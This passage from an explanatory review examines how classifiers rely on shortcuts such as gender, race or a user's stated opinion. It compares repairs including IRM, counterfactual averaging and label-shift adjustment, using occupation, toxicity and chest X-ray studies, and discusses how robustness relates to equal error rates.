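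The percentages in this example come from an experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM), in which colour took the place of gender and the shape of a handwritten digit took the place of work. In the test data, colour matched the label only 10% of the time. A network with standard training was 87.4% accurate on the training environments and 17.1% on the test data. With IRM, the figures were 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey images scored 73.0% on the test data, so IRM had removed most of the reliance on colour.

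### Toxic comments with the link reversed

Colour is an unusually clean shortcut. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) tested IRM on a messier one, the demographic group that a comment is about. Annotators had marked comments from news websites as toxic or not and recorded which groups each comment was about. About 28% of the comments about Black people were marked toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. The experiment does not test how a classifier treats comments by Black authors, because the groups describe a comment's subject.

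The researchers selected comments so that mentions of a group matched toxicity 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Half the comments in each set were toxic, and half mentioned the group. A ready-made language model turned each comment into a vector, and the classifier was a linear boundary between those vectors.

| Group mentioned | Linked, standard | Linked, IRM | Reversed, standard | Reversed, IRM |
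|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| People with mental illness or intellectual disability | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM improved accuracy under the reversed link for three of the four groups, but much less than it had for the coloured digits. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier unaffected by the link could reach about 80% accuracy, based on a model they trained and tested only on comments that mentioned no group. For the three groups that improved, IRM's gains were between a fifth and a third of what was needed to reach that level.

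The classifier still relied on the mentions. If only the mix of groups changed between the two tests, the figures for Black people imply that the classifier with standard training labeled about 93% of comments correctly when they followed the link and 43% when they did not. With IRM, it labeled about 85% and 55% correctly. A separate fairness measure is consistent with this calculation. Among comments with the same label, the error rates for comments about Black people and other comments differed by an average of 50 points with standard training and 30 points with IRM.

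Adragna and colleagues suspected that IRM used the length of a comment instead of mentions of the group. To check, they represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors, and added an explicit marker for whether it mentioned the group. A sum tends to grow with the number of words, while an average does not. Averaged over the four groups, IRM scored 62.3% on reversed data with sums and exactly 50% with averages. Length is not obviously a better feature than mentions. It may predict toxicity equally well in both training environments, but it does not make a comment toxic, and the relationship could easily fail on a site that limits the length of posts.

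The evidence for length is only suggestive. Averaging also gives smaller numbers than summing, which makes the words harder for a classifier to use when training penalizes large weights. The explicit marker would then be relatively easy to use, like the large-valued shortcut in Puli and colleagues' artificial task. Standard training with averages scored only 12% on the reversed data, close to the 10% expected from using the marker alone.

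### The ten occupation pairs after repair

Grunenwald and colleagues had better results with gender and occupation. They used the two parts of their training data (99% and 80% links) as the environments for IRM. This raised average accuracy over the ten pairs from 43.35% to 78.78% on people who did not fit the link.

| Occupations | Accuracy with IRM | Gain over standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney / paralegal | 47.1% | 38.8 points |
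| Chiropractor / nurse | 73.6% | 31.7 points |
| Chiropractor / psychologist | 77.4% | 43.5 points |
| Rapper / psychologist | 79.4% | 39.6 points |
| Professor / psychologist | 79.6% | 57.1 points |
| DJ / paralegal | 81.5% | 6.6 points |
| Physician / nurse | 83.6% | 48.6 points |
| Rapper / paralegal | 86.9% | 9.6 points |
| Rapper / nurse | 87.0% | 34.3 points |
| DJ / nurse | 91.7% | 44.6 points |

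Every pair improved, although the result for DJs and paralegals varied by about 14 points between runs. The average gain was larger for the five similar pairs (43.9 points) than for the five dissimilar ones (26.9 points), mainly because standard training had done so badly on similar occupations.

Accuracy on attorneys and paralegals remained below 50%. The classifier may still have used gender, or it may have stopped using gender but had little else to distinguish the two occupations. The biographies contain enough information to tell them apart, since Matton and colleagues' language models were about 86% accurate on the same occupations after balanced training. But if the frozen language model that Grunenwald and colleagues used does not separate the two occupations well, a penalty on the linear boundary cannot add the missing information.

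This experiment also gave IRM favourable conditions. The researchers used gender labels to build the environments, and about 10% of the training biographies broke the link. A developer with the same labels could have balanced the groups directly. IRM would be most useful when gender was not recorded but the data came from different environments, such as several countries with different gender ratios. The experiment did not test IRM on environments that arose naturally.

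### What the penalty costs

In Grunenwald and colleagues' nine experiments with artificially created links, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than standard training when the link held, and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when it reversed. The largest gain, from 15% to 73%, was on film genres when the label generated the shortcut. If the link could only stay the same or reverse completely, IRM would have higher expected accuracy than standard training once the chance of reversal exceeded a threshold that ranged from 4% to 36% across the experiments.

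The results are less certain for links that arise from a common cause. In a separate search over penalty strengths, standard training beat IRM on reversed data for these links in all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise, the opposite of the main results. For links with the other two origins, IRM did better in five of six cases when all the training labels were correct, at the penalty strength the researchers chose. Its benefit there does not depend on the flipped labels that made the occupation experiment harder.

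A strong penalty can also overcorrect. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into 5% of a set of film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The table shows accuracy on the original reviews and on versions with a matching or misleading name.

| Training | Original | Matching name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
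| IRM, strong penalty | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

IRM made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but also less accurate on the original reviews. On positive reviews, accuracy was 5.1 points higher with Adam Sandler's name inserted than without it, so the penalty had partly reversed the effect of the name. A penalty a tenth as strong reduced the classifier's reliance on the names less, but overall accuracy on the three versions was slightly higher than with standard training (74.5% against 73.9%).

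The occupation test could not have detected this kind of overcorrection. Everyone in it was an exception to the original link between gender and occupation, so a classifier that had learned to associate women with mostly male occupations would have scored well. The gain shows that IRM changed how the classifier used gender, but showing that the classifier had stopped using gender would require a balanced test or one that kept the original link.

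### Why earlier benchmarks found little benefit

IRM did much worse in broader comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) tested nine training methods under the same conditions on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets where the test images come from a different source than the training images. Standard training matched or beat the eight alternatives. IRM's average accuracy also depended on how the researchers chose its settings. It was 66.0% when they used held-out data from the training environments and 62.9% when they left out one training environment at a time.

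In later results, standard training also outperformed more complex methods. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) lists accuracies of 77.6% for standard training and 76.9% for IRM on one DomainBed dataset, and 86.7% and 84.5%, respectively, on another. *ERM++* (2023) reports that standard training with better-chosen settings outperformed every more complex method on the DomainBed datasets it used.

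These benchmarks mostly test whether a classifier can cope with a new kind of image, such as a sketch after training on photographs. Their environments don't necessarily differ in the strength of one particular link, and IRM relies on that difference. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a similar pattern in 2021 work on language by Dranker, He and Belinkov. IRM helped little when the environments were naturally occurring genres of text, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. The positive and negative results are therefore compatible, but the positive ones come from conditions that a developer would rarely encounter by chance.

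IRM also has theoretical limits. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse data in which some features have a stable relationship to the label and others do not. In the linear case, IRM finds the best classifier based on the stable features only if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. Two environments would be enough for one gender cue, but not for a dialect if its spelling, grammar and vocabulary could each vary separately.

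For nonlinear classifiers, they prove that a solution can satisfy the IRM objective almost perfectly, behave almost exactly like the stable classifier on the training data, and still have close to zero accuracy when the correlations reverse. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a solution, but it is a reason for caution about large networks, which can fit nearly every training example and so leave the loss with little slope for IRM to penalise. Group DRO failed for a similar reason when its network had fitted every photograph. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing the language model, but acknowledge that their results may not carry over to a model whose parameters are all trained.

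IRM also has difficulty if label frequencies differ between environments. Suppose half the biographies in one environment describe paralegals but only 10% in another. The same description of legal work should then get log-odds that are 2.2 lower in the second environment, so no single score is right in both, even if the classifier ignores gender. The penalty would discourage the use of relevant information. Grunenwald and colleagues prevented this by keeping the occupations equally common.

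Adragna et al. and Grunenwald et al. also used accuracy on reversed data to choose the penalty in some of their experiments. A developer without reversed data would have to choose it another way, and the results on film reviews show that the choice of penalty matters.

### Averaging over edited biographies

Matton and colleagues developed their method for people who cannot retrain the model at all. It needs no labelled examples and works as follows:

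1. Take a biography and use a separate language model to write a version for each gender, changing only words that reveal gender.
2. Give each version to the original classifier.
3. Take a weighted average of the predicted probabilities.

The log-odds formula explains why this works. The classifier's log-odds for each version are the right log-odds from the content, $z$, plus the fixed adjustment for that gender, $\lambda(s)$. With weights $w_s$ that are the same for every biography, the averaged prediction is

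$$\sum_s w_s\,\sigma\big(z+\lambda(s)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. This average no longer depends on the gender in the original text. It also rises whenever $z$ rises, because every term in it does. Two biographies therefore come out in the same order as they would from an ideal classifier that used only their content, and the AUROC is the same as that classifier's.

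The probabilities are not the same. The table shows the result for a 95% link and equal weights.

| Right probability of "paralegal" from content | Female version | Male version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The order is right, but the average is too close to 0.5. This would not matter to a firm that only needed to rank candidates, but a firm that sent every prediction below 0.8 to a person for review would review far too many.

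Weighting the two versions by the chance, in the training data, that a person with this content is a woman or a man can correct the probabilities. When the content gives "paralegal" a probability of 0.90, the chance that the person is a woman is $0.90\times0.95+0.10\times0.05=0.86$. Weights of 0.86 and 0.14 then give the correct probability, $0.86\times0.994+0.14\times0.321=0.90$.

A user normally cannot calculate these weights without the training data. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the language model assigns to each version of the text. If the model was trained to predict whole biographies, and most of the paralegals in them were women, it should assign a higher probability to the female version of a paralegal's biography. If it was trained to predict only the occupation, its probabilities for the text may be a poor guide to the weights.

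The final procedure, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on unlabelled biographies to choose between equal and estimated weights. It uses the estimated weights only if gender noticeably changes the predictions, the weights don't favour the same gender almost every time, and the weights rise and fall with the content as expected.

### Results on the reversed test

The table gives results for the models that Matton and colleagues trained with a 95% link and tested on reversed data. A lower calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy) is better.

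| Method | Whole text, AUROC | Whole text, calibration error | Answer only, AUROC | Answer only, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.271 | 0.572 | 0.378 | 0.506 |
| Equal weights | 0.913 | 0.176 | 0.945 | 0.151 |
| Estimated weights | 0.930 | 0.051 | 0.814 | 0.229 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.930 | 0.051 | 0.945 | 0.151 |
| Balanced training | 0.938 | 0.067 | 0.945 | 0.078 |

Select-CTTA left the models unchanged and performed nearly as well as balanced training. Consistent with the theory, equal weights ranked the biographies well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and estimated weights worked only for the models that had learned to predict the whole text.

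Select-CTTA lowered AUROC on linked data because gender helps predict the label there. AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.921 for whole-text training and from 0.992 to 0.945 for answer-only training. With Select-CTTA, scores were almost the same on the linked, balanced and reversed sets, as expected if the classifier no longer uses gender.

Consistency across linked and reversed data is more informative than the reversed score alone. Matton and colleagues also tried a simpler correction that doesn't require editing the test biographies. They wrote ten short biographies that said nothing about the person's work, gave each a male and a female version, and used the model's predictions on them to estimate and remove its bias for each gender. With whole-text training, this correction gave an AUROC of 0.933 on reversed data, slightly higher than Select-CTTA, but only 0.804 on linked data, which suggests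 that it had overcorrected and now favoured the opposite association.

Averaging can remove the effect of gender, but it cannot teach a model what it failed to learn about the task. On the maths problems, where a user's stated opinion was the shortcut, Select-CTTA raised the answer-only models' reversed AUROC from 0.077 to 0.676, while balanced training reached 0.791. The proof assumes that a classifier has learned the right log-odds from the content, and a strong shortcut in training can prevent that. A 75% link between gender and occupation may have had the same effect, as the answer-only models improved from 0.837 to 0.886 but balanced training reached 0.947. Each model was trained only once per setting, so chance could also explain part of this difference.

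For models with no fine-tuning, Select-CTTA raised AUROC on the reversed occupation test from 0.762 to 0.792. The gain is small because these models already relied much less on gender. They scored only 0.789 even on balanced data, so most of their errors came from difficulty in telling the two jobs apart. The same models were swayed far more by a user's opinion of a maths solution, and on the reversed test for that task, the method raised AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609.

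### What the method needs

The user has to know which attribute is the shortcut and what values it can take. Someone who suspected gender would not discover that a classifier also relied on, say, the prestige of a person's university. SHIFT could in principle reveal an unexpected shortcut, but it requires access to the model's internal representations. Averaging with equal weights requires only the model's predictions. Estimating the weights also requires the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the input, which many commercial services do not provide.

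The editor has to change every sign of the attribute and nothing else. If it misses a clue, that clue stays in both versions, and averaging does not cancel its effect. If it makes the female version vaguer about the person's work, it changes content that the classifier is supposed to use. Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to rewrite the biographies and Claude Sonnet to check the results, along with automatic checks for problems such as changes in length and leftover gender words. Each biography therefore needs at least one rewrite and one check before the classifier can score its versions, which may be expensive for a system with millions of inputs.

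The test also favored the editor. It included only paralegal biographies that the editor had managed to write in male, female and gender-neutral versions, and most of the reversed set consisted of text the same editor had already rewritten once. The results show that averaging works when editing succeeds, but provide less evidence about how often editing would succeed on an ordinary collection of biographies.

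Dialect would be a harder test of the method. An editor could replace "she" with "he" without affecting a description of legal work, but translating a tweet from African American English (AAE) into Standard American English can change its tone, which a sentiment or toxicity classifier is meant to judge. Matton and colleagues tested the method only on gender and stated opinions, so it is unclear whether it would work for dialect.

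## What does failure under reversal say about behaviour in real use?

If a classifier scores well below chance once the link between gender and occupation reverses, it is almost certainly using gender, but it may still not fail in actual use. Under a pure group shift, its overall accuracy depends on how common each group is among the people it classifies. A reversal test doesn't measure those shares, which depend on where the classifier is used.

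Some of the harm occurs without a shift. In the invented example, the mixed classifier is right for only 40% of female attorneys even when the link is the same as in training. A shift changes how many such people are classified, and therefore whether the problem shows up in overall accuracy.

### How far the link has to move

Matton and colleagues tested their occupation models with the training link intact, absent and reversed, but a real change could fall anywhere in between. Their three results are enough for a rough estimate. AUROC compares paralegals with attorneys in pairs. In each pair, both people follow the link, both break it, or one follows it and the other breaks it. If a share $p$ of each occupation follows the link, then

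$$\text{AUROC}(p) = p^2A + 2p(1-p)\,C + (1-p)^2B,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the shares of pairs of each kind that the models rank correctly. For whole-text training, the three measured scores imply that the models rank about 100% of pairs correctly when both people follow the link, 89% when only one does and 20% when neither does. For answer-only training, the figures are 100%, 93% and 32%.

| People who follow the link in use | Whole text | Answer only | Basis |
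|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.99 | Measured |
| 85% | 0.95 | 0.97 | Estimated |
| 75% | 0.91 | 0.93 | Estimated |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.79 | Measured |
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.59 | Estimated |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.38 | Measured |

Models trained on balanced data score about 0.94 to 0.96 regardless of how many people follow the link between gender and label. By these estimates, models that rely on gender match or beat them when at least about 85% of people follow the link (82% for answer-only training). A fall in that share from 95% to 75% lowers their scores by 0.06 to 0.08, about a tenth of the drop under full reversal. The estimates assume that only the mix of groups changes, and they ignore any effect of editing the biographies.

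The predicted probabilities also become unreliable before the link reverses. On the balanced set, the average gap between the models' probabilities and their accuracy was 27 to 29 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 on linked data.

Milder shifts reduced performance more on the maths problems, where the shortcut was a user's opinion of the solution. Removing the link lowered the fine-tuned models' AUROC from 0.96 to between 0.56 and 0.58, while models trained on balanced data scored 0.70 to 0.79 on the same test. Models with no fine-tuning fell from 0.95 to 0.55. Reversal is also easier to imagine for this task, because a tutoring service might attract students who are confident about wrong answers. It is harder to imagine a country where 95% of attorneys are women and 95% of paralegals are men.

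### X-ray models in new hospitals

Some of the best field evidence comes from medical imaging, because several hospitals have released large collections of X-rays with patients' sex and age, and sometimes their race. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models predicted whether an X-ray showed any of three conditions, or whether it showed no abnormality. The researchers measured fairness by comparing how often the models missed illness in different groups of patients.

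Models that performed better in Boston also tended to perform better elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer as reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. For fluid around the lungs, fairness between age groups in Boston correlated almost perfectly with fairness elsewhere (0.98), but for collapsed lungs, the correlation for fairness across combinations of sex and race was −0.50.

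A model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no abnormality wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate on Stanford X-rays. On Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A pure group shift would not have changed either rate if the cut-off stayed the same, so the X-rays, the labels or the cut-off must have differed too. In the Stanford collection, 10% of X-rays had no finding, compared with 40% in the Boston collection.

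A reversal test changes only the link between sex and disease, but a move between hospitals changes many things at once, so it is hard to attribute the new gaps to a change in that link. Bell and Wang discuss a 2018 study in which a pneumonia model used the metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. The token's position differed between hospitals, so it helped the model predict how common pneumonia was at each one. Reversing the link between sex and pneumonia would not have revealed that shortcut.

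Developers usually have to choose a model before they have data from the new hospital. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, Yang and colleagues found that gaps elsewhere were smaller on average when they chose the model whose representation contained the least information about the attribute than when they chose the model with the smallest gap in Boston. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026), which concerns lung disease in Southern African former miners, describes similar uneven losses of accuracy as a limitation of imported detection systems.

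### When the test set creates the difference

A performance gap between groups can also come from how researchers assemble the test data. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models using patients from Boston and Stanford. When the researchers pooled the patients, AUROC differed significantly between racial groups in 40 models. When they analysed each hospital separately, it did not differ significantly in any. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from Boston, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford, so the pooled comparison was partly a comparison of hospitals. The separate analyses could still have missed moderate differences. In Boston, the AUROC gap for a typical model had to be about 0.08 to reach significance, even before correction for multiple tests.

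Differences in false alarms between groups persisted within hospitals. They were significant in 107 of the 117 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In a typical model in Boston, the group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 X-rays without the condition than the group with the fewest. At Stanford, the difference was 6 per 100.

The log-odds formula predicts this pattern for a model that uses race. Adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the ranking within that group unchanged but changes how many people pass a shared cut-off. But other differences between patients could have the same effect. Among patients of similar age with the same X-ray view, the false alarm gap was still significant in 88 models, though Lotfinia and colleagues caution that this does not identify the cause.

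Tests of gender bias have a related problem. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four collections of photographs used to test models for gender bias. They selected equal numbers of men and women, then trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from a list of the other objects in the picture. These classifiers were right 71% to 81% of the time. Classifiers given only the background, with the person blacked out, were right 58% to 66% of the time. A model that responded only to the objects could therefore appear to respond to gender.

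To measure this effect, Hirota and colleagues altered the photographs without hiding the person's apparent gender. They asked models questions such as whether the person could become a teacher, and compared how often the models answered "yes" for men and for women. Hiding 10% of the objects changed this gap by an average of 20% for one model, LLaVA-OneVision. On one collection, slightly blurring the backgrounds changed it by 166%. Brightness had little connection with gender in most of the collections, and changing it usually had little effect.

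Some of the larger percentage changes may be small in absolute terms. If a model outputs "yes" one percentage point more often for men, a 166% change in that gap is only 1.7 points. Hirota and colleagues excluded only cases where the original gap was below half a point. But the alterations also changed which models looked least biased. On one collection, hiding objects moved the model Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased. Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting how sensitive each bias score is to such changes.

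The objects distort the result if the claim is that the model responds to gender itself. But if women and men appear with different objects in real photographs, a model that responds to those objects will also treat women and men differently in use. The unaltered photographs may be the better test for predicting that difference, provided they resemble the photographs the model will receive.

### Adjusting to the new link

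The repairs described so far mostly try to stop a classifier from using the attribute. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) argues that this discards useful information. If the link between gender and the label changed, a classifier that could estimate the new link could still use gender correctly.

Their method assumes a pure group shift. The classifier has to predict the label $y$ and attribute $z$ together, which gives a probability for each of the four groups. For a biography $x$, the corrected probabilities are

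$$P_{\text{new}}(y,z\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\text{train}}(y,z\mid x)}{P_{\text{train}}(y,z)}\;P_{\text{new}}(y,z).$$

Dividing by each group's share of the training data removes the old link, and multiplying by its new share applies the current one. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

The biography of the woman in the earlier example supports "attorney" with a probability of 0.90 on content alone. In training, 95% of people followed the link, so the classifier gives her only a 0.32 chance of being an attorney. The table shows the correction after a full reversal, assuming her gender is clear from the text.

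| Step | Female attorney | Female paralegal |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's original probability | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Divide by training share (0.025 and 0.475) | 12.9 | 1.43 |
| Multiply by new share (0.475 and 0.025) | 6.11 | 0.036 |
| Rescale | 0.994 | 0.006 |

If the new link were absent, all four shares would be 0.25 and she would get 0.90, the answer from content alone.

The new shares are normally unknown, but the method can estimate them from unlabelled biographies:

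1. Start with the training shares as a guess.
2. Correct the probabilities for every new biography using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the biographies to get a new guess.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the guess stops changing.

Suppose attorneys make up 95% of the women in the new data, compared with 5% in training, and content indicates the right occupation 90% of the time. The estimated share of attorneys among women rises from 5% to 28%, 67%, 84% and 89% in the first four rounds, then approaches 95%.

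Sun and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the label and sex as the attribute. They trained on data with a strong link between the two and tested on 21 sets in which the link ranged from the same as in training to its reverse. Standard training did worse as the link in the test set moved further from the one in training. Classifiers designed to ignore sex performed about equally well on all the sets. The adjusted classifier matched them when there was no link and beat them when there was a link in either direction, so its scores formed a U-shaped curve.

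The method needs accurate probabilities. When Sun and colleagues left out a step that corrects the classifier's overconfidence, performance fell and the estimates of the new shares seemed to get worse. The method also needs labels for the attribute in training and a batch of examples from the new setting. Its most serious limitation is that it assumes each group's content stays the same. The evidence from hospitals suggests this assumption often fails, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unlikely to help with other kinds of change.

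### Should a classifier use gender when it helps?

Using an attribute can be justified in medicine. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 90% of people with a disease and 90% of people without it. If 20% of one population has the disease, someone from that population who tests positive has a 69% chance of having it. In another population, where only 2% have the disease, the chance is 16%. If the two populations are equally large, a doctor who ignored which one patients came from would tell everyone who tested positive that the chance was 53%, which is too low for the first population and too high for the second.

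This argument holds only if accurate predictions are good for the person concerned. In recruitment, a classifier that adjusts to a mostly male profession gives a female attorney a lower score because few other women are attorneys. She might reasonably object even if the adjustment makes the classifier more accurate on average. If recruiters then find fewer women, the profession stays mostly male, and the next adjustment will lower women's scores again.

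Sun and colleagues accept that there can be valid reasons not to use an attribute at all. They also say that developers should check whether a particular use of sensitive information benefits people. They answer the fairness objection by arguing that people often demand equal treatment because they want models to work well in populations with a different make-up, and that adjustment can achieve this. Their argument addresses one purpose of equal treatment, but it does not answer the female attorney's objection.

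The disagreement is partly about what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang give the example of predicting tides from how bright the night is. Brightness does not cause tides, but both depend on the phase of the moon, so the link is stable and useful. Few people would object to using it, so being non-causal is not enough to make a correlation objectionable. Adjusting to the new link solves the problem if the objection is to instability, but better estimates of the link do not help if the objection is that gender is irrelevant to legal work or that using it is harmful.

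Causation can still matter in deciding what is relevant. Yang and colleagues point out that sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, so a model for that disease should rely on sex as much as its true effect warrants. Race may be related to disease only indirectly, for example through income, and that relationship can vary between places and over time. They argue that the people who deploy the model should decide whether to use race as a stand-in for such causes.

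### Robustness and equal error rates

A classifier can stay accurate under a reversal and still treat men and women very differently. The table shows this for four invented classifiers, using the earlier test sets of 500 attorneys and 500 paralegals, with equal numbers of men and women. Content again points to the right occupation 90% of the time, except for the second classifier, which interprets women's biographies less accurately than men's.

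| Classifier | Linked accuracy | Reversed accuracy | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender | 90% | 90% | None |
| Less accurate on women (75% against 95%) | 85% | 85% | 20 points |
| Uses gender, no adjustment | 95% | 5% | 100 points |
| Uses gender, adjusts to the new link | 95% | 95% | 100 points |

The last classifier is the most accurate and robust to reversal, but it misclassifies everyone who does not fit the current link between gender and occupation. Because that link is so strong, gender outweighs content in every decision. The classifier labels every man an attorney on the linked set and every woman an attorney on the reversed set.

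Equal error rates guarantee one kind of robustness. If a classifier is equally accurate for male and female attorneys, changing the mix of men and women among attorneys cannot affect its accuracy on attorneys, and the same is true for paralegals. But a classifier can be robust to reversal without having equal error rates. The second classifier's accuracy does not fall under reversal only because both test sets are half women, and it would fall in a population with more women.

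In their appendix, Sun and colleagues describe when robustness and fairness coincide. If the relevant content does not depend on gender among people with the same label, the best predictor for balanced data has equal error rates for men and women, and its average error stays the same when the link between gender and label changes. The log-odds formula relies on the same assumption about content. Both aims are therefore easiest to achieve together when male and female attorneys do the same kinds of work.

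Sun and colleagues trained photo classifiers to treat the groups as equally common, then adjusted them to the test data. On Waterbirds, where the link between bird and background is much weaker in the test data than in training, the adjustment raised accuracy for all four groups, and worst-group accuracy rose from 88.4% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the link is similar in training and test data, the adjustment raised accuracy for the larger groups and lowered it for the smaller ones.

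| CelebA group | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 91.4% | 97.6% |
| Men, not blond | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Blond women | 95.9% | 80.7% |
| Blond men | 84.7% | 51.3% |

Average accuracy, weighted by the size of each group in the test set, rose from about 93.2% to 95.5%, but the classifier now mislabelled nearly half the blond men.

Removing the attribute can also create unequal error rates. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) consider representations that have the same distribution in every population. Suppose 40% of one population and 10% of another have a disease. A classifier that uses such a representation has to diagnose the same share of each population. If it diagnoses 25% of each, it misses at least 15 of every 40 ill people in the first and wrongly diagnoses at least 15 of every 90 healthy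 people in the second.

Parikh and colleagues prove that if representations match only among people with the same label, the match still holds after a pure group shift, whereas a match between whole populations generally does not. On census data used to predict income, standard training gave an AUROC of 0.89 and a score of 0.28 on their measure of unequal error rates. Matching whole populations raised that measure to 0.40 and reduced AUROC to 0.79. Matching people with the same label lowered the measure to 0.08 and reduced AUROC to 0.86. On data about crime in different communities, however, matching within labels raised the measure from 0.20 to 0.28.

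These results seem to conflict with the hospital study, where models that revealed less about an attribute tended to be fairer in new places. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier methods may have helped because they failed to remove all the demographic information. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) gives an example of partial removal. Erasing the information in chest X-ray representations that a linear classifier could use to predict sex, race and age narrowed the gaps between age groups in the rate of missed illness.

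When a disease is more common in one population than another, equalising error rates means that the same score cannot indicate the same chance of illness in both, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. In the hospital study, among models for recognising normal X-rays, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in how well their probabilities matched reality. If ill patients in one population tend to be more seriously ill, matching the two populations' representations can also make a severe case in one look like a mild case in the other.
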